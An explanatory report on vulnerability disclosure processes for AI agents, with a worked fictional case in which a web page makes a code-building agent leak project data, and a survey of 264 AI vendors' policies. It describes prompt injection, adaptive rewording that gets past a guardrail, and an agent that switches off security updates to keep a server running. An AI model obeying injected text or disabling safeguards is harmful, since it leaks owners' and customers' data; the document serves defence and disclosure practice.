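# Vulnerability disclosure processes for AI systems: how outside reports reveal undiscovered flaws and regulatory non-compliance

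## What a vulnerability disclosure process is and what AI agents change

A vulnerability disclosure process is how an organisation receives, checks, fixes and makes public the flaws that outsiders find in its systems. These outsiders are usually security researchers, but customers, business partners and members of the public also report problems. *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP)* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, dates the practice in computing to the late 1980s and finds a precedent in the mid-1800s, when locksmiths exchanged information about weaknesses in locks. Organisations run such processes because their own testers miss some flaws, which is the starting point of CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cyber security agency wrote with the National Security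 Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

Most processes follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports privately and publication follows once a fix is ready or an agreed period has passed. The finder usually reports a vulnerability, which is a weakness that someone could exploit to break a system's security. The term "flaw" is broader and covers any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, with or without an attacker. People can often safely use the two terms interchangeably for ordinary software, but not for AI agents.

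### The stages of the process

Two international standards cover vulnerability disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2018) covers an organisation's dealings with outsiders, which include receiving reports and telling users about remedies. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the organisation handles a vulnerability between those two steps. The contents list in CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 30111:2020* (2020), the unmodified European adoption, includes preparation, receipt, verification, remediation development, release and post-release, with further clauses on staff roles, legal advice, confidentiality and supply chains. Both standards are due for revision. The current edition of ISO/IEC 30111 applies to vendors, but the working draft of the next one, which ISO now titles "Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes", applies to anyone who handles vulnerabilities. That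 would include a company that uses an AI agent it had no part in writing.

An organisation publishes a disclosure policy to tell outsiders where to report flaws, what they may test and what they can expect in return. CISA wants the scope to be as wide as possible because attackers ignore boundaries such as a list of permitted network addresses, but it also wants researchers to exploit a weakness only as far as they need to confirm it. The policy should contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and within the rules. Many organisations also place a text file called security.txt at a known location on their website. RFC Editor's *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* defines its format, a set of labelled fields such as "Contact" that both people and programs can read. CISA warned US federal agencies in *Binding Operational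 Directive 20-01* that when no reporting channel exists, people who find flaws turn to their own social networks, and some give up.

The organisation acknowledges a report once it arrives. CISA suggests replying within two or three business days. It advises against routing reports through customer support, where staff may overlook them, undervalue them or accidentally disclose them.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the report is valid, how severe the problem is and who must act. Validation normally means reproducing what the reporter saw, which is why policies ask for a summary and a minimal demonstration. To rate severity, many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns judgements about technical impact and ease of exploitation into a number from 0 to 10. The score does not reflect each customer's circumstances, so a vulnerability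 scored 8 can be an emergency in a hospital and a nuisance on a test server. CISA advises triage staff not to assume that customers have already put the recommended protections in place.

Developers then write a fix or, if they can't, a mitigation such as a changed setting. They should also look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the product. Before releasing the fix, the organisation shares it with the reporter, who checks that it works. This check is easy to skip, but it takes little effort because the reporter already has a working test.

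A vulnerability is published in an advisory that anyone can read without a login, and usually also in a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record. Each CVE identifier refers to one known vulnerability, so hospitals, software suppliers and scanning tools can all use the same name for it. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, authorised organisations assign the identifiers and publish the records. Many of these organisations are suppliers covering their own products, but researchers and bounty providers can qualify too. Some vendors prefer a silent fix, which they ship without mentioning the vulnerability, but far fewer customers install it. The customary limit on secrecy is 90 days, which is the maximum GCSB recommends for New Zealand agencies. Long secrecy gives less protection than it seems to, because attackers may find the same weakness on their own.

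For ordinary software, customers become safer when they install the fix, not on the publication date. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adds a separate deployment phase for this installation.

In the last stage, the organisation investigates why its own tests missed the problem and adds a test that would have caught it. It also looks for patterns across reports, because it won't learn about its blind spots by fixing each problem separately. CISA recommends telling senior leadership which classes of vulnerability keep recurring, with supporting figures.

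The best-known evidence on whether disclosure makes vendors fix flaws sooner comes from conventional software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to examine how public disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch. Disclosure raised the instantaneous probability of a patch (the chance that a vendor who has not yet released one does so at a given moment) nearly two and a half times. Because the study examined publication, it supports publication deadlines more directly than it supports channels for receiving reports. It also covered products whose makers were able to write a patch.

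### How it differs from bounties, red teams, incident response and whistleblowing

Several neighbouring arrangements also bring problems to light, and organisations sometimes take one of them for a disclosure process.

| Arrangement | Who finds the problem | Who hears first | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure process | Any outsider, uninvited | The organisation, or an outside coordinator | Triage, fix, publication |
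| Bug bounty | Outsiders, with the prospect of payment | The organisation, or the platform that runs its bounty | Triage and fix, payment for valid reports, publication if the terms allow it |
| Commissioned red-team test | Testers whom the organisation hires or employs | Whoever ordered the test | A private report; the organisation decides what to fix and what to publish |
| Incident response | The organisation's own monitoring, or someone the incident has harmed | The response team | Containment, recovery, an account of harm that has already occurred |
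| Whistleblowing | An insider who knows of wrongdoing | An internal channel, a regulator or the press | An inquiry into conduct, and often legal protection for the insider |

A bounty programme is a disclosure process that pays for reports and attaches terms to the payment. GCSB treats bounties and disclosure processes as separate, and requires New Zealand agencies to state in their policy whether they pay. CISA urges suppliers to read the rules of outside bounty programmes before signing up, because some use non-disclosure agreements that rule out coordinated disclosure. Bounties may also cover only some of the flaws an organisation needs to know about. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) noted that OpenAI's bounty accepted weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure but treated issues in the AI itself as out of scope.

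Red-team testers attack a system on its owner's behalf, so their work is limited to the questions the owner thought to ask, the systems it listed and the time it paid for. People who report flaws uninvited don't work within those limits, which is the main reason to expect outside reports to add something even where internal testing is good.

The categories also overlap. A report becomes an incident when triage shows that somebody has already exploited the weakness. It can also reveal a legal problem, because a weakness that exposes customer records may put the organisation in breach of privacy law even if nobody meant harm. GCSB tells agencies that in such a case the legislation governs how they handle the report, and in some jurisdictions the report also triggers a statutory deadline. The engineer reading the inbox may therefore be the first person in the company to see evidence of non-compliance,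 and may not recognise it.

### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools such as email, files or code execution. Suppose a small importer sets one up to read mail from suppliers, enter invoices into the accounts and answer routine questions. The model interprets the text and decides what to do. The importer's written instructions state the job and its limits. The tools let the agent send mail and create accounting entries, and its memory holds notes from earlier work, such as which supplier bills in euros. Connections link it to the mailbox, the accounting service and perhaps the web. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from allied countries, lists much the same components and points out that each one gives attackers more to target.

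Prompt injection is text placed in an AI system's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In the importer's case, a stranger sends what looks like an invoice but contains a request to forward the supplier list to an outside address. A clerk would find this odd and ask someone. The model receives the importer's instructions and the stranger's mail together as text and cannot reliably tell instructions from data, so it may comply. If it does, the mail tool sends the list using permissions the importer granted. No one has stolen a password, and the activity log shows a trusted agent sending an email, as it normally does. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which someone with few rights gets a more powerful party to act for them.

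### What changes for disclosure

Validation is the first step that becomes harder, because an agent may act differently on identical requests. ASD's ACSC attributes this to the randomness built into the model, differences in the other text in its context, and changes in the agent's surroundings. A member of the triage team therefore learns very little from trying the reported input once and seeing no problem. Suppose an injection succeeds in one run out of twenty, which is enough for an attacker who can email thousands of companies. Assuming independent runs, five attempts will show nothing 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power), and it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem. Fixes are hard to check for the same reason, since twenty clean runs after a repair would occur 36% of the time even if the repair had done nothing.

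So a useful report on an agent has to state how many times the reporter tried and how many attempts worked, and the organisation has to decide what rate counts as a defect. Cattell and colleagues illustrate this with a spam filter. Everyone expects it to let some spam through, so a report of one missed message is almost useless, while a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is very useful. They also accept that some behaviour is so unacceptable that a single occurrence counts as a defect. Cases between these extremes require judgement, and a vendor that dislikes a report can dismiss it on statistical grounds that nobody outside can verify.

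A flaw in an AI model may also have no clean patch. Developers can fix a programming error where it occurs in the code, but training data shapes a model's behaviour, so there is often no line to correct. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) described a competition to harden image classifiers against deceptive noise. The winning entry's accuracy dropped from 79% to 62%, and it still failed against the same kind of alteration more than half the time, despite additional training on over a billion images. Those figures are old and concern image recognition, so they can't be applied directly to today's agents, but fixes for agents are also partial. ASD's ACSC says that strong controls on what an agent reads can "partially mitigate" common risks. In practice, much of the repair is made to the system around the model. For example, the importer can remove the agent's right to write to unknown addresses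 or have a person approve each message.

Lohn and Hoffman concluded that disclosures should put mitigations ahead of patches and should reach the users who carry the risk, not only the vendor. Putting mitigations first seems right for agents, but announcing a weakness to users when nobody can fix it also informs attackers. Lohn and Hoffman answered that attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle and rarely work outside the laboratory. For example, camouflage on a missile launcher fails if a single camera frame reveals the launcher. Prompt injection, however, needs to work only once on an agent that can send mail or run code. There is still a case for warning deployers (the organisations that put the agent to use), but the case for publishing full demonstrations early is weaker than it was in 2022.

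Divided ownership also complicates reporting. One company developed the importer's model, a second may have built the agent software around it, a third supplies the connection to the accounts, and the importer wrote the instructions and granted the permissions. The reporter often cannot tell which of them should receive the report. The recipient may not be able to either, since a bad outcome can result from a chain of small decisions across components whose logs are not linked. The minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the identifier system, record a working group's view that most issues arise in the applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. If so, the well-known model developer is often the wrong company to contact first. The same group has drafted a playbook on when problems such as prompt injection should receive a CVE, so even the people who run the system have not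 settled that question.

Some weaknesses are in the models themselves, and several models can share them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting systems for AI flaws and found that the reporter must notify each developer of a shared flaw separately. In conventional disclosure, an outside coordinator such as CISA or CERT/CC can partly solve this problem by bringing the affected parties together, and it can stand in for a supplier that has no process of its own. The importer could at least accept reports about software that others run on its behalf and work with the reporter to get them to the right vendor, as GCSB asks public agencies to do.

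When a model is hosted, evidence of a flaw can disappear. The importer reaches the model over the internet, and the developer can change it at any time without a version number the importer would notice. Cattell and colleagues point out that nobody outside can reproduce a flaw of this kind once the developer has fixed it, and that CVE records for hosted services are rare. A researcher may therefore be unable to show that the flaw existed, and a deployer may be unable to work out how long it was exposed. Hosting also lets the developer repair the service for every customer at once, which largely removes the wait for customers to install a patch. But a later change to the model can undo a repair even if the agent's own code stays the same. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to act on a report they need to know the model, its version, the product or interface through which the reporter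 reached it, and the location. Most of the forms in their survey have a standard field only for the model's name.

Finally, an agent can do harm without anyone breaking a security rule. The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, as Cattell and colleagues quote it, requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. StandICT.eu's *vulnerability disclosure*, a summary of ISO/IEC 29147, has a somewhat broader test, the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent with the task of keeping a server running as many hours as possible, which switches off security updates because they require a restart. There is no attacker, and the agent used only permissions it had, but its owner would certainly want to know. This case could arguably violate an implicit policy that servers receive their updates,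 but it is harder to fit an agent that consistently gives one group of customers worse answers than another under a security policy. A security team that applies the CVE definition can close both reports as invalid and still be following its own rules. Because of this gap between vulnerabilities and flaws, researchers have proposed separate reporting systems for flaws. Cattell and colleagues, who favour one, define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, so a developer has to write that intent down before anyone can show a departure from it.

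## Singapore's guidance for AI agents, worked through for one system

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) writes its AI security guidance for system owners, the organisations that deploy an AI system and are responsible for it, even when somebody else built it. Most guidance on vulnerability disclosure is written for software makers. In October 2024, CSA published security guidelines for AI and a Companion Guide of practical controls. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), published on 17 June 2026 after a ten-week public consultation, is an addendum to both on AI agents. Its control 4.5 is titled "Establish a vulnerability disclosure process".

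The control addresses the threat that an attacker will exploit a vulnerability unknown to the system's owner to run malicious code or access data. It assigns responsibility to three groups and gives one line of advice on implementation. For more detail, the owner has to turn to the two documents it cites: CSA's own disclosure policy and the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The toolkit is a good introduction, but it focuses on websites, and its two worked response plans cover malicious scripts in web pages and abandoned web addresses.

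The control is voluntary. CSA's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) "are not mandatory", although the agency strongly encourages owners to consider them, and the addendum is voluntary too. By contrast, ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, sets out its content as requirements. The addendum also excludes AI safety, so it covers an agent that an attacker turns against its owner, but not one that does harm without being attacked.

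### The same control in the 2024 guidance and in GovTech's framework

The 2024 version was just as brief. *Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issues security guidelines for AI systems*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the control as "a feedback mechanism for users to report potential vulnerabilities". That wording leaves out people other than users who find flaws, and it doesn't mention regulatory non-compliance. In *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, CSA lists the control alongside anomaly monitoring under operations and maintenance, which makes sense because outside reports can catch problems that monitoring misses.

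Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) has its own framework, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (ARC), set out in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025). ARC starts from what an agent can do, such as search the web or run code, then links each capability to risks and each risk to technical controls. A governance team rates every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and ignores those below a threshold it has chosen. Developers declare their systems' capabilities and controls on a checklist, which the team audits. All of these steps happen inside the organisation, and none gives outsiders a way to report anything. The closest entry to CSA's threat in ARC's draft risk register is late detection of failures because of limited monitoring.

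The register does include legal risks, such as generated content that violates regulations, sensitive content that creates "reputational, legal, or compliance issues", personal information that an agent repeats in breach of data protection requirements, and copied material that infringes intellectual property law. It also covers safety hazards such as biased decisions, which CSA's addendum leaves out. An organisation that wants outside reports to reveal legal problems can take the reporting channel from CSA and the list of legal risks from GovTech, but it has to connect them itself. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that ARC has not been evaluated empirically, so the register is better used as a checklist than as a measure of risk.

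### Company A and VibeCoder

In one of the addendum's fictional examples, Company A uses VibeCoder, Vendor V's agent for building web apps, but can't see how it works internally. Khoo and colleagues have a nearly identical example, in which people without technical training describe an app in plain language. The agent writes the code, runs it, shows a preview and then deploys the app to a staging environment, where users test it before release. To do this, it needs to search the web, run code, manage files and data, and change system settings. Khoo and colleagues counted 48 risks that apply to such an agent, 25 of which exceeded their imaginary company's threshold.

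The rest of the Company A example is invented, but it builds on the two documents that the control cites and on CISA's guide for suppliers.

If Vendor V supplies the logs, Company A can see what its staff typed, which tools the agent called and what data it sent out. Company A can't inspect the model, the vendor's hidden instructions or the filters around them. So it can confirm a leak and stop it, but only Vendor V can explain or repair it.

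Because three groups are responsible, each may expect another to answer the inbox. Company A therefore settles who makes each decision before it publishes anything.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a report is valid and how severe it is | The security lead |
| Switching off a tool, or the whole agent | The security lead, alone and at any hour |
| Switching it on again | The manager who owns VibeCoder, with the security lead's agreement |
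| Whether the company must notify a regulator or customers | Legal counsel |
| How to repair VibeCoder | Vendor V |
| When to publish | Vendor V for the product, Company A for its own data, both in agreement with the finder |

One person can switch a tool off, but two people are needed to switch it back on, because a needless day without a tool does much less harm than a day of leaks.

### The disclosure policy

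NCSC supplies a model policy that an organisation can copy. Most of it suits an agent well enough, but several clauses would cause trouble.

The first is legal permission. CSA's policy sets out how finders, system owners and SingCERT, the national computer emergency response team, work together on a report. CSA says the policy is neither a bug bounty nor a programme that permits researchers to test organisations' systems, so Company A can't rely on it to give finders permission to test. NCSC's model policy doesn't help much either, since its legal clause mainly states that finders have no permission to break the law. The sample safe-harbour wording in CISA's guide goes much further, because the supplier also promises to make its authorisation known if a third party sues the finder. That promise matters here because VibeCoder runs on Vendor V's servers. Company A can't give permission on the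 vendor's behalf, but it can at least state publicly that the finder kept to its rules.

A ban on high volumes of requests is sensible for a website, but it can prevent finders from collecting the evidence they need about an agent, since a flaw that appears once in fifty runs may take 150 runs to demonstrate. CISA's examples of activities that a policy may prohibit include repeatedly accessing the system, and prohibiting that could have the same effect. Company A replaces the ban with a daily allowance.

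NCSC's model also forbids finders to discuss a vulnerability through any channel not listed in the organisation's security.txt file. Read literally, this would stop a finder from telling Vendor V. Another clause excludes reports of "non-exploitable vulnerabilities", which would rule out reports of an agent that leaks data without any attacker. The ban on social engineering needs clarifying, because text that deceives an agent resembles a trick played on an employee. Company A wants to hear about text that deceives the agent, but doesn't want anyone to try tricking its employees.

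| Clause | Company A's wording, in summary |
|---|---|
| Scope | The company's VibeCoder workspace, the apps built in it and any data the agent can reach. Harmful behaviour counts even without an attacker. |
| Reporting | A secure web form, open to anyone, with or without a name |
| Permitted tests | Account holders may make up to 200 runs a day in a test project with made-up records. They may have the agent read web pages and files that they have prepared themselves. |
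| Prohibited tests | Tricking staff, opening other people's projects, overloading the service, or continuing after real data appears |
| Data | Finders keep only what the report needs, and delete it within a month of the fix at the latest. |
| Response | Acknowledgement within three working days, a triage decision within ten, and an update every two weeks |
| Legal protection | The company treats good-faith research under these rules as authorised, takes no legal action over it and confirms this to third parties. |
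| Other parties | Finders may also report to Vendor V. The company passes on a finder's name only with consent. |
| Publication | On an agreed date, by default 90 days after the report, with no non-disclosure agreement |
| Payment | None, but public credit for finders who want it |

The ten-day limit for triage and the one-month limit for deletion come from NCSC's model. The three-day limit for acknowledgement comes from CISA; NCSC allows five days. Company A follows NCSC's advice to give the security.txt file an expiry date less than a year ahead, so that someone has to check now and then that the form still works.

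### The report

The finder is a developer at one of Company A's suppliers who has a guest account in Company A's VibeCoder workspace. While building a shared ordering app, the developer notices that the agent follows instructions in a page of documentation it has just read. The developer prepares a test page, fills a project with made-up records and finds that the page can make the agent send project data to an outside address.

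NCSC's form requires the affected asset, a description and the steps to reproduce the problem. Name and email are optional so that people can report anonymously. Company A keeps these fields and adds others for the agent.

| Field | What the finder entered | Why Company A wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Product, model and version | VibeCoder, with build number and date; model not shown | Vendor V can match the build to a model |
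| Access route | Guest account, in a browser | Shows what rights an attacker needs |
| Tools enabled | Web search, code execution, file access | Shows what to switch off |
| Starting state | A new project for each run, with memory off | Makes later runs comparable |
| Number of attempts | 20 runs, 3 leaks | Determines how many runs a check needs |
| Logs | Session identifiers and times for all 20 runs, and the requests that reached the finder's server | Lets the company find the same runs in its own records |
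| Data seen | Made-up records in two leaks, apparent customer records in the third | Determines whether to call legal counsel |
| Others informed | Nobody | Shows who else needs to agree on timing |

The logs of the 17 failed runs are also useful, because comparing them with the three leaks may show what the leaks had in common. Company A makes the version field optional because VibeCoder doesn't show users which model they have, and requiring an answer would turn away people who have found a real flaw.

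A report about prompt injection submitted through the form may contain the text that misleads agents. If Company A uses an AI assistant to summarise incoming mail or sort support tickets, that text could mislead the assistant too. So the form stores test pages as locked attachments, and a person reads them.

### Day 0 to day 3

The report arrives on a Monday morning. The form assigns it a reference number for both the finder and the company to use, and sets its status to "Open: New", the first state in NCSC's scheme. The security lead reads the report that morning.

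The finder believes that real customer records left the company during a test, so this report is an exception to NCSC's reassurance that an unexpected report is neither an attack nor a cyber incident. That reassurance is true of most reports and stops people from panicking. Here, the security lead calls legal counsel at once, without waiting to reproduce the flaw, because in some jurisdictions a legal deadline may already be running. Counsel first asks Company A to preserve evidence. Vendor V deletes session logs after 30 days, so Company A asks it the same afternoon to keep them.

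ARC's register would only partly help a less experienced colleague make that call. The obvious entry for this report, prompt injection through malicious websites, describes an agent that follows unintended commands and doesn't mention the law. Data protection appears in a different entry, on agents that repeat personal information. A colleague will miss the legal side unless they file the report by its result as well as its cause. Company A therefore marks every entry in its register that mentions privacy, regulation, contracts or intellectual property, and whoever does triage calls counsel if the *result* of a flaw matches a marked entry. Counsel also wants to hear of any sign that someone other than the finder has used the flaw.

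The next step is containment. The security lead switches off VibeCoder's web search tool and repeats the finder's steps to test the change. It isn't enough, because the agent can also download pages by running code. Khoo and colleagues argue for managing capabilities instead of individual tools, since several tools may do the same job and one tool may do several. They are concerned with writing controls that last, but the point also applies to switching things off. Company A has to remove the agent's ability to reach the outside world by any route, so the security lead also turns on Vendor V's setting that blocks outgoing connections from the code environment.

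If the vendor had offered no such setting, Company A could have withdrawn the agent's access to company data instead. Blocking the agent on Company A's office network would not have worked, because the agent runs on Vendor V's machines. While the restriction is in place, staff can still build apps, but the agent can't look up documentation or fetch new software packages. The manager who owns VibeCoder learns of the restriction the same day, and is told when the security lead will review it.

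On day 1 the finder receives an acknowledgement, thanks and a question about whether the third leak's records are still on the finder's server. They are, so counsel asks the finder to keep them sealed until the company has identified the customers, then delete them and confirm the deletion in writing.

By day 3, Company A has learned from its logs where the records came from. An employee had copied a table of 212 customers from the live sales system into the workspace to make a demonstration look realistic. Company A's rules forbid this, and data protection law may too. Its risk assessment had assumed that staging contained nothing sensitive. Khoo and colleagues reason similarly about their own example, rating the impact of deleted files at 3 out of 5 partly because the app never leaves staging. Company A's assumption was wrong, and had probably been wrong for months.

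The finder reported a technical flaw and knew nothing about the copied table. The company discovered its breach of the rules only because someone had to explain a line in the report. An internal security test would probably have used a clean project with made-up data, so it wouldn't have revealed the breach.

### Reproducing a flaw that appears only sometimes

Under NCSC's procedure, the organisation follows the finder's steps and contacts the finder if it can't reproduce the problem. NCSC doesn't specify how many times to try. For an agent, the organisation can calculate that number from the success rate of the finder's steps, as in the earlier one-in-twenty example.

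Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once has to bring this down to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Success rate of the attack | Chance that five attempts show nothing | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
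|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 15% | 44% | 19 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 2% | 90% | 149 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

For small rates the answer is close to 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. Halving the rate therefore doubles the work.

The finder saw three leaks in 20 runs, or 15%. At that rate, 19 attempts would give Company A a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. But 20 runs are too few to pin down the rate, and a standard 95% confidence interval extends from about 3% to 38%. If the true rate is 3%, Company A needs 99 attempts for the same chance, and with only 19 it would have a 56% chance of seeing no leaks and wrongly doubting the finder. It therefore plans 100 runs in a separate test project, with made-up records and the web tool on.

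Eight of the 100 runs leak data. The report is valid, and its status changes to "Open: Triaged". Company A's best estimate of the leak rate is now 8%, with an interval from about 3.5% to 15%.

If none of the 100 runs had reproduced the flaw, closing the report would have been a mistake. The company would first have compared its build number, tools and starting state with the finder's, because an update by Vendor V over the weekend could explain the different results.

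The calculation requires independent runs, which take some effort to achieve with an agent. If VibeCoder keeps notes between sessions, an early run can influence all the later ones, so each run needs a new project with an empty memory. A hundred runs within one hour may also share a temporary condition on the vendor's servers, so Company A spreads its runs over two days and records the build number each time. When runs influence each other, a hundred of them usually provide less information than a hundred independent runs would.

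Company A next rates severity, scoring prompt injection through websites at 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. Khoo and colleagues give the same scores in another of their examples, a research agent, because real cases exist and the attacker needs no access to the system. The 8% rate doesn't justify a lower likelihood score, since an attacker can leave a page online and wait for the agent to read it repeatedly.

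### Handing the report to Vendor V

If a third party manages the product, NCSC advises discussing the report with that party. Company A does so on day 3, through the contact in Vendor V's security.txt file. It sends the test page, the build number, a list of the enabled tools, the session identifiers and the results of both sets of runs. It leaves out the customer records because the vendor doesn't need them and another copy would add to the legal problem.

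Company A asks Vendor V whether the weakness affects other customers, whether anyone has already exploited it, what customers should do in the meantime and when a fix will be ready. Only the vendor can answer the first two questions, because only it can search every customer's logs. The finder agrees to an introduction and then discusses technical details directly with the vendor's engineers. CISA warns that a secret is more likely to leak when many participants share it, so the discussion stays among these three parties.

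Counsel also checks the contract between the two companies. Its confidentiality clause could prevent Company A from passing the vendor's findings to the finder, or from telling its own customers what went wrong. Companies can negotiate an exception for security reports much more easily when they sign such a contract than in the middle of a case.

Vendor V replies on day 7 and accepts the report. Not every vendor would, since vendors differ on whether they treat prompt injection as a vulnerability. If Vendor V had not replied, Company A could have turned to SingCERT, which has a role in CSA's policy alongside the finder and the system owner. If Vendor V had replied that customers are responsible for restricting their agents' tools, the suggested state under NCSC's scheme would have been "Informative", which closes a report that is useful but won't lead to a fix. That state might suit the vendor's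 records, but Company A's agent would still be leaking. Company A therefore adds its own state, "Open: contained, with vendor", and keeps the report there until its own exposure has ended, whatever the vendor decides.

On day 11 the finder receives the triage decision, within the ten working days set by the policy. Company A, which doesn't control the date of the fix, follows NCSC's advice to organisations not to commit to one. It continues to send an update every two weeks, even when there is little to say.

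### Checking the fix

Khoo and colleagues list three controls for this type of risk: a guardrail that detects injected instructions, a filter for web content before it enters the model's input, and a search service that returns structured results, used in place of scraping whole pages. On day 31, Vendor V releases a guardrail.

Company A first wants to know whether the guardrail does anything. If the rate were still 8%, 36 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, so 36 runs are enough to show an improvement. Whether the agent is now safe to use is a much more expensive question. Suppose that *n* runs after the fix produce no leak at all. The highest rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n* this is approximately

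*p* = 3/*n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty clean runs show only that the rate is below about 10%, and 300 show that it is below about 1%. To get the bound down to 0.1% takes 3,000.

Company A makes 300 two-minute runs, a total of ten hours of agent time, and sees no leaks. It can't conclude that the flaw is gone. If the attack still worked 1% of the time, an attacker whose page the agent read 300 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success. If it worked 0.1% of the time, the company's test would miss it 74% of the time, and an attacker with 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Attackers can often make more attempts than testers can, especially if they target every VibeCoder customer at once.

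A more serious weakness is that the bound applies only to the one page that Company A tested 300 times. An attacker who sees that page fail will write another. Suppose the guardrail stops all but one in 200 rewordings of the attack, and the ones it misses work half the time. Repeating the original page, which the guardrail stops, will never reveal this. Even 300 different rewordings, run once each, would have a 47% chance of all failing. An attacker trying one rewording after another would need about 400 attempts on average for a first success, and would then have a page that works half the time. The attacker can do all of this in their own VibeCoder account, where Company A does not see it.

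The rule of three assumes that future attacks and the test runs are drawn at random from the same source, but an attacker who adapts picks the exceptions on purpose. Khoo and colleagues raise the same problem in discussing the risk that remains after controls are in place: guardrails trained on past attacks may not recognise new ones. The 1% figure is still useful as a check against the old page, but it is a poor guide to how the system will handle the next page.

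This is why the finder's retest is more useful for an agent than for a website. Company A asks the finder to confirm that the original page now fails and to try to get around the guardrail, with the same allowance of 200 runs a day. On day 38 the finder reports that one of eight reworded pages gets past the guardrail in two of 25 runs.

Vendor V's second fix, on day 59, lets VibeCoder send data only to addresses that the customer has approved, and ordinary software outside the model enforces the list. Even if a malicious page fools the agent undetected, the data can reach the attacker only if an approved site offers a way to pass it on. Company A can examine this fix as it would any other access control, by reading the settings and testing each outbound route, so the number of clean runs matters much less. It approves nine addresses, all sources of documentation and software packages, and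 the agent can't upload anything to them. On day 66 the manager and the security lead together switch the web tool back on.

### Publication

All three parties agree on day 90. Vendor V writes the main advisory because the flaw affected every customer who had web access switched on. CISA's list of contents for an advisory includes a description, the affected products and versions, the root cause, a severity score, any known exploitation and how customers can recognise it, the fixes and mitigations, the CVE identifier and credit to the researcher. VibeCoder is a hosted service whose customers never install a version, so the advisory gives the dates between which the flaw existed instead of version numbers. It also states which tools had to be switched on, so that customers can tell whether they were exposed. The advisory leaves out the test page because other agents may have the same weakness.

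Company A publishes a shorter notice about its own part. Counsel handled notice to the 212 customers separately and much earlier, on a timetable set by law, because a company may not delay a notice it owes to the people affected just to keep an unfixed flaw secret. The finder has confirmed in writing that the customer records no longer exist, and asks for credit by name.

The report's status becomes "Closed: Remediated", but some work continues. After each new build, Company A reruns the original test page 36 times, which gives it a 95% chance of noticing if an update has brought the flaw back at its old rate. It writes a response plan for prompt injection, modelled on NCSC's two plans for websites, and rehearses it in a tabletop exercise, as CISA recommends. It also searches every other staging project for customer data and finds two more copied tables, which no outsider had reported.

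## What 264 AI vendors accept: channels, scope and legal protection

In the VibeCoder example, Vendor V had a security contact and accepted a report about prompt injection. Many real vendors have no contact, and most have no published position on prompt injection. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found no way to report a flaw to 96 of them (36%). The University of Edinburgh team presented the study at USENIX Security in 2026.

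### The vendors and their channels

Piao and colleagues took their vendors from nine AI product categories listed by Gartner, a market research firm. The categories include model providers, code assistants, chatbot platforms and data science software. They counted a company with several products once, under its most central product. They left out businesses that only install a chatbot on their website, so the sample contains companies like Vendor V but few deployers like Company A.

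To find the policies, the researchers searched security.txt files, the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and search engines, then checked each company's website. They may have missed some channels, but they expect that someone reporting a flaw would have the same trouble finding them.

| Channel | Share of the 264 vendors |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty | 40% |
| Unpaid disclosure programme | 16% |
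| Only a contact address or form | 8% |
| None found | 36% |

Ten of the bounties are private, so only invited researchers can see what they cover. Only 8% of model providers had no channel for reporting flaws, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers find such platforms harder to reach than a public app, but customers load a lot of their own data into them.

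The team then divided the text of the 168 policies it had found into 15 standard elements, such as scope, response times and safe harbour. Only 48 vendors, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The team split the AI passages in those policies into 422 short units and sorted them by theme. Two researchers first sorted the same 100 units independently and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One researcher then sorted the rest.

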